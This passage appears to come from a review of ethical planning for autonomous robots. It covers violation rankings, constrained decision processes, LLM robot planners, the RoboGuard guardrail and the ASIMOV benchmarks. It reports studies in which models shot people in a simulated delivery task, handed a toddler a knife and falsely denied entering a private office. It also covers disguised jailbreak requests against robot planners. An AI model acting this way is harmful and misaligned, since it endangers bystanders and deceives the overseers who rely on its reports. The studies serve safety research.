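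Counting violations level by level can lead the robot to choose a different plan than the 2016 rule would. Suppose the policy ranks hitting a diver, a swimmer or a kayaker as equally serious. Plan A hits the diver and the swimmer. Plan B hits the kayaker, enters the reserve, breaks a buoy and damages the robot. Under the 2016 rule as Dennis states it, the plans' worst violations are equally serious, so the robot chooses A because it breaks two principles and B breaks four. If the robot counts level by level, it chooses B, which is clearly better because it hits one person instead of two. A designer could easily miss this difference because both methods put the most serious principles first.

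The 2022 method also includes the robot's own task in the ranking, at a position set by a number called the degree of morality. In the paper's example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, then wait, or it can sound a loud horn. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, which includes using the horn near an operating theatre, and its second is never to annoy anyone. If prompt delivery ranks below both values, the robot asks. For urgent surgery, an operator can move prompt delivery above the second value, and the robot then uses the horn unless it is near the theatre.

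The same setting affects which plan the survey robot chooses. If mapping the bay ranks last, the robot chooses Mooring, as it did under the 2016 rule. If mapping ranks above staying out of the reserve, it chooses Reef. At the lowest degree of morality, mapping would outrank even the diver's safety, so the researchers recommend restricting the setting's range.

Comparing two given plans this way is easy, and so is explaining the choice, because one value or group of values always decides it. Establishing that the robot is in a dilemma can be much harder. That problem is PSPACE-complete, because the planner has to show that every plan breaks a rule. The method also assumes a known environment in which the result of every action is certain, which is doubtful in a strong current.

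### Getting the task done within an ethical limit

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, allow for uncertain results. They use a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action, along with a reward for progress on the task. A policy π specifies an action for every state, and its value Vπ is the total reward to expect from following it. The robot solves

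maximise Vπ subject to ρ(π),

where ρ(π) is true if the policy is ethical. The researchers keep ethics out of the reward because a small change to a reward can change behaviour unpredictably, and because mixing the two lets the robot trade one for the other.

They offer three versions of ρ, each a simplified form of a moral theory:

- Forbidden states, from divine command theory: the policy must have no chance of entering any state on a list.
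- Duties, from the theory of prima facie duties: each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance.
- Examples, from virtue ethics: the policy may use only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state.

Complying with ethical rules usually reduces the value of the best policy available to the robot. The price of morality is the largest such reduction over all starting states. The researchers measured it for a simulated car on three journeys through a small city.

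| Limit on the car | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Follow cautious examples | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Also follow examples that avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

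In two of these rows, the car loses exactly the same amount of time under divine command theory and virtue ethics, because the forbidden states and the cautious examples both keep it at or below the speed limit and slow it down near crowds. The content of the rules evidently mattered more than the theory behind them. The 94% loss on the second journey also shows how much a reasonable-sounding preference can delay the car if it closes the fast roads.

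In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car follow moral requirements, once by changing its reward and once by defining duties. With duties, every expert produced an optimal policy that met the requirements, in 24 minutes on average. Changing the reward took 45 minutes, and most of the results were either too slow or broke the requirements. This is a good argument for keeping duties separate from the reward, although seven people is a very small sample.

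If no policy satisfies ρ, the system is "unrealizable", and Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the design. That is sensible before launch, but it doesn't help a robot already drifting towards a diver. When the operator forbids all three results in the bay, the method returns no policy, but the version with duties can still return one. With penalties of 10 for Drift, 2 for Reef and 4 for Mooring, and a tolerance of 3, only Reef is acceptable. If the tolerance rises to 5, Mooring becomes acceptable too, but the robot still chooses Reef because that plan finishes the survey.

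The tolerance limits the expected total penalty, so it can allow a small chance of a disaster. A 1% chance of a penalty of 100 adds only 1 to that total, so a policy could carry that risk and stay within a tolerance of 3. An operator who wants to rule out any chance of the robot killing someone also needs to make that outcome a forbidden state.

### One current, three different answers

| Method | Plans chosen or permitted |
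|---|---|
| Ranking of violations (Dennis and colleagues) | Mooring |
| Duty-based test (Lindner and colleagues) | Drift or Mooring |
| Utilitarian test | Reef |
| Do no harm | Drift |
| Asimovian test | None |
| Do no instrumental harm | Any of the three |
| Double effect | Mooring |
| Temporal values, task last (Grandi and colleagues) | Mooring |
| Temporal values, task above the reserve | Reef |
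| Forbidden states (Svegliato and colleagues) | None |
| Duties with a tolerance of 3 | Reef |

The disagreement over Reef and Mooring comes mostly from the scores and rankings people give the methods. If broken coral counted as −5 instead of −2, the utilitarian test would permit Mooring and not Reef. If damage to the robot ranked above entering the reserve, the 2016 rule would choose Reef. Setting these inputs means deciding how much a reef is worth, and reasonable operators could disagree about that.

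The "do no harm" test requires the robot to drift whatever numbers the operator enters, because the test ignores any harm that would have happened anyway. It suits a machine that is harmless when switched off, but it is a poor choice as the only check on one that keeps moving when its motor stops, which includes most vehicles at sea and all aircraft.

### Breaking off a task to help someone

A robot's order can conflict with a moral reason to do something else. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle whose user orders it to save one person, John. It could pick up Sheila on the way, but John would then die before it reached him. The grid also contains hazard zones, which a rule forbids the vehicle to enter. They compared five designs on this case and then on 1,000 random ones, each with five victims. The last column comes from tests in which hazard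 zones did not slow the vehicle down.

| Design | What it does in the example | Assigned victim saved in random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Drives through hazards towards John | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Drives through hazards to Sheila; John dies | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Avoids hazards and saves John | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Avoids hazards and goes to Sheila; John dies | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Avoids hazards, saves John, then picks up a third victim, Max | 81.1% |

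Under the dutiful design, the robot makes a detour only if it can still save its assigned person afterwards. This design saved an average of 1.54 people, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic design. This rule seems like it could prevent the dithering seen in the Bristol experiments.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that purely utilitarian reasoning has limits, but their utilitarian design is unusually short-sighted. It compares the current state with the state just after the robot picks up the extra person. John is often still alive then, so his later death is not counted, even though the formula subtracts 100 points for each death. A utilitarian planner that simulated the whole mission would predict that John dies if the robot goes to Sheila. The results are therefore better evidence for looking further ahead than for or against any moral theory.

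The same table shows that an unbreakable rule can prevent a rescue. The amoral vehicle ignored the hazard rule and saved the assigned victim every time, while the deontic and dutiful vehicles never broke the rule and lost that person in about 19% of cases. When entering a hazard zone took six units of time instead of one, the result reversed, and the amoral vehicle saved 72.6% while the deontic one saved 81.3%. A rule against hazards helps when they slow the vehicle down. When they don't, ranking a life above the rule would have let the vehicle break it.

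### Who sets the ranking?

All these methods need people to supply rankings, values or tolerances. A common suggestion is that the people affected should review and approve them. Dennis and Fisher argued in 2024, with a convincing example from their own work, that this is not enough.

One smart home controller used the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. If a fire broke out at night, the house was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. But people needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, and the controller would not evacuate the house. The designers could not at first agree on a fix, though they later leaned towards treating the electricity use as a separate side effect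 of the lights.

Anyone reviewing that list of values would probably have approved it. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also testing the system in specific situations, for example by checking that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night. For the survey robot, an operator could require that no setting leads it to choose Drift when another plan would spare the diver. Such a case is much easier to judge than whether coral should count as −2 or −5.

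Newer tools are meant to reduce the work of writing the rules. In Zhong, Song and Pagnucco's *Principles2Plan* (2025), an expert describes the planning problem and chooses broad principles such as privacy. A language model then drafts specific rules, which the user reviews and prioritises before a planner uses them. Drechsler and Plump's method also has adjustable priorities, and it explains how it resolved each conflict. Such explanations would help a reviewer more than a list of plausible rules, which a busy person may approve without working out their consequences.

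People may also disagree about the ranking. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that a system could satisfy everyone's ethical frameworks at once. But each added framework can only remove policies, which makes it more likely that no acceptable policy is left. A group that cannot agree on a ranking would do better to settle the likely conflicts before launch than to give the robot everyone's prohibitions.

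### Duties that begin after a breach

Once the robot has chosen Reef and entered the reserve, every remaining plan breaks the rule G¬in_reserve, whether the robot leaves in one minute or stays all afternoon, so the rule gives no reason to leave. The robot needs a further rule, such as "if you are in the reserve, leave by the shortest route". Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after the agent has broken another duty. Temporal logic can express a simple version, G(in_reserve → F¬in_reserve), which requires the robot to leave eventually.

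Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built such duties into a planner for a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid whose centre square is normally off limits. The planner uses defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. One of its rules has the form

cube ⇒ₒ ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4).

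The symbol ⇒ₒ introduces an obligation, and ⊗ introduces the obligation that applies if the robot breaks the previous one. The cube must stay out of cell 4, the centre, and if it enters, the robot must push it to the nearest legal cell.

The researchers tested this by adding a rule mid-task that cancelled any permission to use the centre and ordered the cube back to its starting square. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment. In 112 of those it had been there with permission, so the robot was in breach only because the rules had changed. Under the repair duty, the cube left the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs (75%). Anyone who changes a robot's rules during a mission should therefore specify what it must do if it is already breaking the new ones.

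*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) handles changing and conflicting rules more cautiously. Its agent carries out a plan only after proving it permissible, and it treats an obligation merely as permission to act. This check can block a plan, but it cannot produce a repair. A robot obliged to leave the reserve would be allowed to leave, but it would do so only if it had another reason to propose that plan.

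The robot-arm experiment also compared forbidding violations with penalizing them. One agent discarded every action that it predicted would break the rule. Another subtracted a fixed amount from a plan's score for each violation, so it would cross the centre if the shortcut gained more points than the penalty removed. The agent with penalties reached its goal in 95.8% of runs but kept the whole cube out of the centre in only 44.8%. The stricter agent reached its goal in 66.2% and kept the cube out in 65.5%. Its success rate was low partly because breaking the rule could turn a sign on the grid red, which created contradictory instructions about the centre. The designers had made the robot freeze when this happened, which is safe for an arm beside a table but would not be safe for a vehicle in a current.

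Repair duties depend on the robot correctly detecting when it has broken a rule. Waldner and colleagues found that the stricter agent's duty to leave the centre was triggered 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the planner had misjudged the cube's position and it was not in the centre. On the grid this wasted a few pushes, but a survey robot that wrongly calculated it was in the reserve might turn back towards the diver it had just avoided.

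## Do the checks still work when a language model writes the plan?

Planners that rank violations can choose only actions whose effects someone has already written down. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can instead plan from a sentence such as "map the bay but mind the divers". This lets operators give it jobs its designers never considered. But nobody can list all its possible plans before launch, so a safeguard has to check each plan as the robot produces it.

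### From a sentence to a list of commands

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues used a planner of this kind on a wheeled robot. The designers give the language model a description of every command the robot can carry out. For example, "goto" takes the name of a destination and returns "true" if the robot gets there. Mapping software supplies a text list of the places around the robot, the paths between them and the objects at each place. The model uses all this and the user's instruction to write a sequence of commands. The robot's other software carries them out, and the model revises the plan as the map grows.

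The survey robot's map might contain four lanes and a diver beside lane 3. That line of text is the planner's only information about the diver.

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that works out the steps of a task and tracks progress until the robot has finished. It can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A vision-language-action model turns words and camera images into the motor commands that move the robot. The planning model accepts text, images, video and sound but produces only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

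*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz in which a planning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled a humanoid's arms and hands. The robot succeeded in 96% of its pick-and-pack operations.

This division resembles the naval one, with the planning model replacing the strategic level, but a language model has no table where an officer can look up the robot's next goal. Suppose the survey robot has five commands and can apply each to any of 12 places. That makes 60 possible steps and about 6 × 10¹⁷ possible ten-step plans. The plan the model writes depends on the wording of the instruction, the contents of the map and, at some settings, chance. Checking one finished plan is still easy,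 because a program only has to go through its ten steps.

### A constitution in plain English

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because nobody could program rules written in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a model a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language at the start of its prompt. They also give it a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and ask whether the instruction violates the constitution.

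In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The tested model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered that this violated a rule about fire and electrical hazards and proposed turning off the stove first. Sermanet and colleagues call this kind of common sense "semantic safety" because the danger depends on what things are and not just where they are, so a collision check would let a robot put a soft toy on a hot stove.

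Nobody could list every such danger by hand, so the researchers generated rules from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model proposes a dangerous change to a photograph, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The model then describes possible situations and writes good and bad instructions for each, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The situation matters because the same instruction can be sensible in one and dangerous in another. For example, cutting up a table with a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dishes.

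The same process produced the questions in the ASIMOV benchmark, along with others based on hospital injury reports. The benchmark's test set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. The model's answers matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time with the best generated constitution, more often than with human-written constitutions or none at all. Automatic amendments that added nuance to the rules raised the score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

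An 84.3% match means the model disagreed with people on about one instruction in six. Some of these disagreements may be matters of taste, because the question was whether an instruction was desirable, not just safe. Rejecting a harmless instruction also lowers the match rate as much as accepting a dangerous one, so an operator can't use the figure to estimate how many accidents to expect or how much useful work the robot would refuse.

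A constitution would still help the survey robot with cases that its operator forgot. For example, "do not endanger people in the water" covers a child on a paddleboard, whom "no diver within 50 metres" misses. But the broader rule is less precise because it leaves the safe distance to the model. An operator who wants a specific distance should keep it as a separate constraint.

### Good answers and bad actions

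Answering questions about danger is easier for a language model than avoiding danger while controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

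The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the rates do not predict how often a household robot would make such mistakes. The comparison between text and simulation is still fair because both used the same situations. It suggests that a model's high score on written questions, which make up much of the ASIMOV benchmark, may greatly overstate how safely it would control a robot.

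Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, tested a different kind of failure using a simulated robot that had to deliver a package. Its tools included a gun it did not need for the job. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In another, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

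Nobody had given the delivery robot the job of deciding whether to shoot the attacker, though some people might defend doing so to save the worker. An operator who read only the instruction "deliver the package" would not expect it to shoot anyone. The two experiments also call for different safeguards. A fixed filter that blocks the command "fire" would have prevented every shooting without recognising a protester or an attacker. A filter for the knife would have to recognise both the knife and the toddler, so it could fail for the same reason as the model.

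Later versions of the ASIMOV benchmark put more weight on action. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models can identify physical risks and the right time to step in. They also trained models to reason explicitly about the limits of a particular robot body before choosing an action. The newest general version, ASIMOV-Agentic, was released with Gemini Robotics 2. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tests are much closer to the decisions a robot makes on a mission, but the announcement gives no scores.

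Gemini Robotics ER 2 can also stop a robot when someone comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says the model also monitors live video for spills and slips while the robot works. This monitoring is useful, but a learned model can miss a person. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the similar stopping feature in an earlier version "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot working near people therefore still needs an ordinary proximity sensor that can cut the power by itself.

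### Turning a general rule into a constraint for the scene

With a constitution, a language model both interprets the rules and decides whether a plan breaks them. In RoboGuard, the guardrail that Ravichandran and colleagues built, a language model still interprets the rules, but a conventional program checks the plan.

Before the mission, a designer writes a few general rules. The researchers used three, which told the robot to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas. During the mission, a second language model receives these rules, the robot's commands and the current map. It never receives the user's instruction, so a badly worded or malicious request cannot influence it directly. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in this place and writes the result as a constraint in temporal logic. RoboGuard then joins the constraints from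 all n rules:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

In the bay, the rule against harming anyone might become G¬goto(lane_3), which means "never go to lane 3". Suppose the planner proposes visiting lanes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. RoboGuard turns the constraint into a state machine with a safe and an unsafe state. It then runs the plan through the machine. The first two steps leave the machine in the safe state, but the third moves it to the unsafe one, so RoboGuard rejects the plan.

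The obvious repair is to survey lanes 1, 2 and 4. Ravichandran and colleagues describe their method as following the original plan as closely as the constraints allow, but their printed algorithm only returns the plan unchanged if it passes and φ_safe if it fails. A robot that stays where it is also satisfies "never go to lane 3", so something else has to turn that constraint into a plan that surveys the other three lanes.

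The researchers prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the language model proposed. This is an advantage over a constitution, because no wording in the plan can get past the state machine. But the proof takes φ_safe as given. If the second model fails to apply the rule about harm to the diver, RoboGuard will approve a route through lane 3 and the proof will still hold. In the tests, RoboGuard's failures came from constraints that the second model missed or got wrong. For example, some cases required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

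### What RoboGuard's tests measured

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including entering a dangerous area, blocking an emergency exit and hitting a person. They worded each in ten ways and tried all 70 requests on three types of simulated map, giving 210 trials for each way of asking. They also ran 35 harmful requests on the wheeled robot itself. Both the simulated and physical tests included ten safe tasks, such as finding an object. The percentages show how often the robot's software complied with the request.

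| Request | Setting | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe task | Simulation | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, asked plainly | Simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, disguised | Simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Safe task | Wheeled robot | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, asked plainly | Wheeled robot | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, disguised | Wheeled robot | 100% | 0% |

The large improvement in the table comes entirely from the disguised requests. When someone asked plainly for something harmful, the planner nearly always refused even without RoboGuard, so adding it made little difference. The disguised requests represent deliberate misuse, which according to EconoTimes is also the focus of ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark Google DeepMind released alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5.

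The usual worry on a survey is that an honest operator's reasonable request will lead to a dangerous plan, and none of the rows covers that case. The safe tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so there was little for the constraints to block. The 100% success rate therefore shows that RoboGuard doesn't interfere when there is no danger, but not how much of the bay a robot would map if a diver were in lane 3.

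The 0% result on the real robot is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the 35 trials were independent, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The trials used five wordings of each of seven behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 35 unrelated cases would.

One trial on the wheeled robot shows why writing constraints during the mission is useful. The robot was told to find a person and collide with them. Its map was empty, so there was nobody to protect yet, and RoboGuard let it explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the approach. The same process could protect a diver who arrives halfway through a survey, if the sonar detects the diver and the mapping software adds them to the map.

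The checks worked better when the second model reasoned step by step before writing its constraints. In simulated office buildings, disguised requests got through 4.3% of the time with this reasoning and 12.8% without it. The rate reached 25.7% when the researchers removed the reasoning and also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The logic was the same in every test, so the difference came entirely from how well the model interpreted the rules.

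A vehicle at sea would face two further problems. First, RoboGuard and its planner both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that runs on remote servers, so a submerged robot could not reach it. Smaller models can run on board, but the one Parada describes for robots without an internet connection controls movement and does not plan missions. Second, RoboGuard's constraints deal with commands and named places, so a rule against going to lane 3 does not help if a current is carrying the robot there. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where the physics of motion is critical to safety.

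### A governor that classifies task descriptions

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose a learned alternative for robot arms. The name recalls the 2009 governor for armed robots, but the new design has no list of prohibitions. It passes a written description of the task to a small language model that has learned from everyday examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The model estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe, and the governor calculates a risk score:

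R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − max(p, 1 − p)) + 0.2 Var(p, 1 − p).

The second term is largest when the model's uncertainty is high, and the third when it is low. If R reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The only possible labels are safe and unsafe, so all three terms in the formula depend only on p, and R always rises with p. Any threshold on R is therefore equivalent to some threshold on p. The governor is a text classifier with a cut-off as its only symbolic part.

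The classifier also makes too many mistakes for this job. In a test on 2,782 descriptions, it was right about 73% of the time. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). A lower cut-off would catch more dangerous tasks but also stop more harmless ones. During training, the model's error on familiar examples fell almost to zero while its error on new examples roughly tripled, which means it was memorising the familiar ones. The researchers acknowledge this overfitting but describe it as consistent with a conservative safety filter, even though such a filter should rarely miss a dangerous action.

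The researchers tested the governor on simulated task descriptions, not on a real robot. They reported that it did not significantly reduce efficiency, but they gave no figure. The governor's only input is the task description, and "survey lane 3" sounds equally harmless whether or not a diver is there. Better training would not solve this problem. The governor might reject an obviously bad instruction, but on this evidence nobody should rely on it to protect people near a robot.

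### Should a language model command the mission?

The Naval Postgraduate School group would let AI supply single behaviours, such as searching an area, but not control the mission. Its main concern is responsibility, because an officer can fairly answer for a robot only if they can foresee what it will do. The group therefore requires that the operator fully understand the orders and that nothing change their meaning between approval and execution. The orders must also contain only behaviours that the vehicle can reliably carry out, including recognising when it has failed or is about to break a constraint.

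Current results support the first requirement as a reason to keep language models out of top-level control. The officer cannot review 6 × 10¹⁷ plans, and the delivery experiment shows how far a model can depart from a simple instruction. Three of the five models never fired the gun, but an officer could not have worked out which three by reading their instructions. The naval group wants officers to be able to make that kind of prediction.

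The second requirement is a problem even for a well-guarded model. An officer might approve the sentence "do not harm anyone", but RoboGuard turns it into different constraints in each new scene, which the officer never approves. This flexibility lets RoboGuard deal with a person who was not on the map at launch. A fixed rule such as "no diver within 50 metres" keeps its meaning throughout the mission, but it does not protect the child on the paddleboard. A sensible design would use both, letting the generated constraints add to the officer's limits but never relax them.

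Other results count against the naval position. The group has dismissed some AI approaches to robot ethics as undemonstrated, but this is now out of date as a description of AI planning in general. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans and supervises long tasks, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that Claude has planned a rover's route on Mars. A plan also doesn't have to come from a small table to be checkable. RoboGuard can test any finite plan against a finite set of constraints, so the undecidability argument doesn't rule out this kind of check. However, the check happens after the officer has approved the mission, so it cannot provide the officer's foresight.

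The naval group may also underestimate the risk of using AI in single behaviours, because a language model may misreport what it did. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although Bhamidipaty and colleagues judged that it knew or suspected it had. If a model like this ran the search of area A, it might report "success" after crossing a shipping lane. Keeping AI out of the top level would not prevent this. Separate software that the model cannot influence has to report violations.

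The argument for the naval view is strongest for vehicles that are out of contact. A planner that fails 4% of the time may still be worth using in a factory, where a technician can pick up a dropped part, but nobody is there to correct a robot under the sea. The tests of RoboGuard, the Claude models and the delivery robot also took place on land or in simulations of it, so they provide no evidence about planning with poor sonar in a strong current.

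Operators could still use language models without giving up the officer's review. Ashore, a model could turn "map the bay but mind the divers" into a short table of goals, and the officer could check every entry before launch. A model on board could then choose the order of the lanes within the survey goal, while a separate program would enforce the 50-metre limit whatever the model planned.

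## How does the robot know it is about to break a rule, and when must it ask a person?

A program can enforce a 50-metre limit only if it has a reliable estimate of where the diver is. Brutzman and colleagues therefore require every ethical constraint to have a true-or-false answer that can be determined.

A constraint can fail this requirement because its wording is too vague, or because nothing on board can supply the answer in time. Proportionality, the legal limit on harm to civilians, is too vague. Brutzman and colleagues call the concerns behind it "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable", so by their own requirement a person has to judge it. "Stay 1,000 metres from every ship" is exact, but the robot's instruments may not be able to detect every ship and measure its distance in time.

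### Sensor error and drifting position

A sonar gives an estimate of distance, and the estimate has an error. Suppose it puts a ship at 1,050 metres, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The estimate satisfies the constraint, but there is about a 31% chance that the ship is really closer than 1,000 metres. To bring that chance down to 1%, the tactical level has to report a violation when the measured distance reaches

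1,000 + 2.33 × 100 = 1,233 metres.

The software now compares a measurement with a number, which always gives a true or false answer. But somebody had to choose the 1%, and that choice affects how often the robot stops work for a ship that was never too close. The 1% figure belongs in the mission orders for the same reason that people set the ethical governor's certainty threshold before a mission.

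A missing echo is harder to interpret than an inaccurate one. There may be no ship, or layers of water at different temperatures may be bending the sound away from one that is there. The search-and-sample mission requires the robot to be able to detect ships within 5,000 metres. A self-test can show that the sonar works, but not that sound is travelling that far through the water at the time.

A submerged robot may also be wrong about its position, because satellite navigation signals do not reach it. Between fixes, it has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. An unmeasured current of half a knot would carry it one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, in two hours. A robot that calculated it was 1,500 metres outside a shipping lane could then be inside the lane while every check still returned "true".

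Drift matters for rules about places, such as lanes, reserves and borders, but not for the rule about keeping away from ships, because the sonar measures that distance directly. To keep the position error small, an operator can limit the time between fixes. If the strongest likely current is half a knot and the safety margin is 1,000 metres, the robot needs a new fix at least every 65 minutes. It may have to surface to get one, which puts it among the ships it must avoid.

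Brutzman and colleagues argued in 2013 that the underwater environment is fairly free of moral hazards, because charts show most seabed infrastructure, while trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. That is fair if the comparison is with a city street. But a chart helps a robot only if the robot knows its own position accurately, and charts don't show where divers are.

### Six and a half minutes of warning

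Even an accurate measurement may arrive too late. Twenty knots is 10.29 metres per second, so a ship that the robot first detects at 5,000 metres, heading straight for it, reaches the 1,000-metre limit in

(5,000 − 1,000) / 10.29 ≈ 389 seconds,

or about six and a half minutes. This assumes that the robot stays where it is.

Six and a half minutes sounds long enough to consult somebody, but it is the time until the violation, and the robot needs part of it to get out of the way. If the ship holds its course at speed v, and the robot starts moving when the ship is at distance D, the slowest speed that will keep the robot at least R metres away is

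u = v × R / D.

With v at 20 knots and R at 1,000 metres, each minute spent deciding raises the speed the robot needs.

| Time spent deciding | Distance when the robot starts to move | Speed the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 m | 4.0 knots |
| 1 minute | 4,383 m | 4.6 knots |
| 2 minutes | 3,765 m | 5.3 knots |
| 4 minutes | 2,531 m | 7.9 knots |
| 6 minutes | 1,296 m | 15.4 knots |

A robot with a top speed of 5 knots has to start moving when the ship is still 4,000 metres away, which gives it 97 seconds to decide. A violation of the 1,000-metre rule is therefore "imminent" for that robot at 4,000 metres. If poor conditions cut the detection range to 3,000 metres, the robot would need to travel at 6.7 knots from the moment it detected the ship, so it could not obey the rule.

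Asking a person is of little use in a case like this, because the right action is obvious and a reply that takes three minutes comes too late. The robot should move first and report afterwards. It should ask a person only questions it cannot answer from its sensor data, and ask them at a point in the mission when it can wait for a reply.

### Why most hostile alarms are false

Whether a contact is hostile is a question of that kind, since the answer depends on the intentions of the people on board. Software can still estimate it from a contact's shape, movement and radio signals. Take a classifier that is right 99% of the time, both for hostile contacts and for harmless ones, in waters where one contact in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 contacts, it would produce these results:

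| | Classified as hostile | Classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile contacts | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 harmless contacts | 999 | 98,901 |

There are 1,098 alarms, and 99 of them are correct. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(hostile | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

Only about 9% of the alarms are correct, although the classifier is right 99% of the time. Harmless contacts are so common that 1% of them outnumber all the hostile ones. A robot that fired at every alarm would attack about ten harmless contacts for each hostile one.

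The figure depends heavily on what share of the contacts in the robot's area are hostile. If one in ten is hostile, the same classifier is right in about 92% of its alarms. A commander who reads "99% accurate" on a specification therefore cannot tell how far to trust an alarm without also estimating that share.

The classifier does much better at clearing contacts, as only one of the 98,902 that it classifies as harmless is hostile. This fits the naval group's view of where machine learning should be used. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, Brutzman (2020) accepts that learned filters can help to identify contacts from noisy sensor data, but he leaves applying rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict to human judgement.

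A second check on each alarm helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If a different sensor is also right 99% of the time, about 91% of the contacts that both sensors classify as hostile really are hostile. But an enemy will try to make both sensors wrong at the same time. For example, two sensors that rely on radio emissions will make the same mistake about a ship that carries a false transmitter.

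Mission orders can get around the problem by making the constraint depend on whether an authorised person has confirmed that the contact is hostile. The robot can always determine this, because it either has a valid message or does not. But the condition is met even when the person is wrong, so whoever sends the message must make the difficult judgement about whether the contact is hostile.

### Four naval missions

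Brutzman and colleagues (2020) worked out where those messages should come in four missions of increasing difficulty. They divided each mission into observe, orient, decide and act stages. At the orient stage, the robot classifies each contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown and applies the rules of engagement. They consider the simpler sense-decide-act cycle common in robotics unfit for delegating force because it leaves out the orient stage.

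| Mission | Robot's job | What makes it difficult | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find a sailor in the water and track them until rescue | A ship and its aircraft are working in the same place | Order the robot to stand off, or steer it themselves |
| Lifeboat tracking | Find a lifeboat over the horizon and stay with it | Long distances and times, with an unreliable link | Monitor, communicate and coordinate the rescue |
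| Pirate attack | Overtake small boats chasing a merchant ship, warn them, and attack if ordered | Escalating slowly over a long mission | Confirm the identification and order any lethal force |
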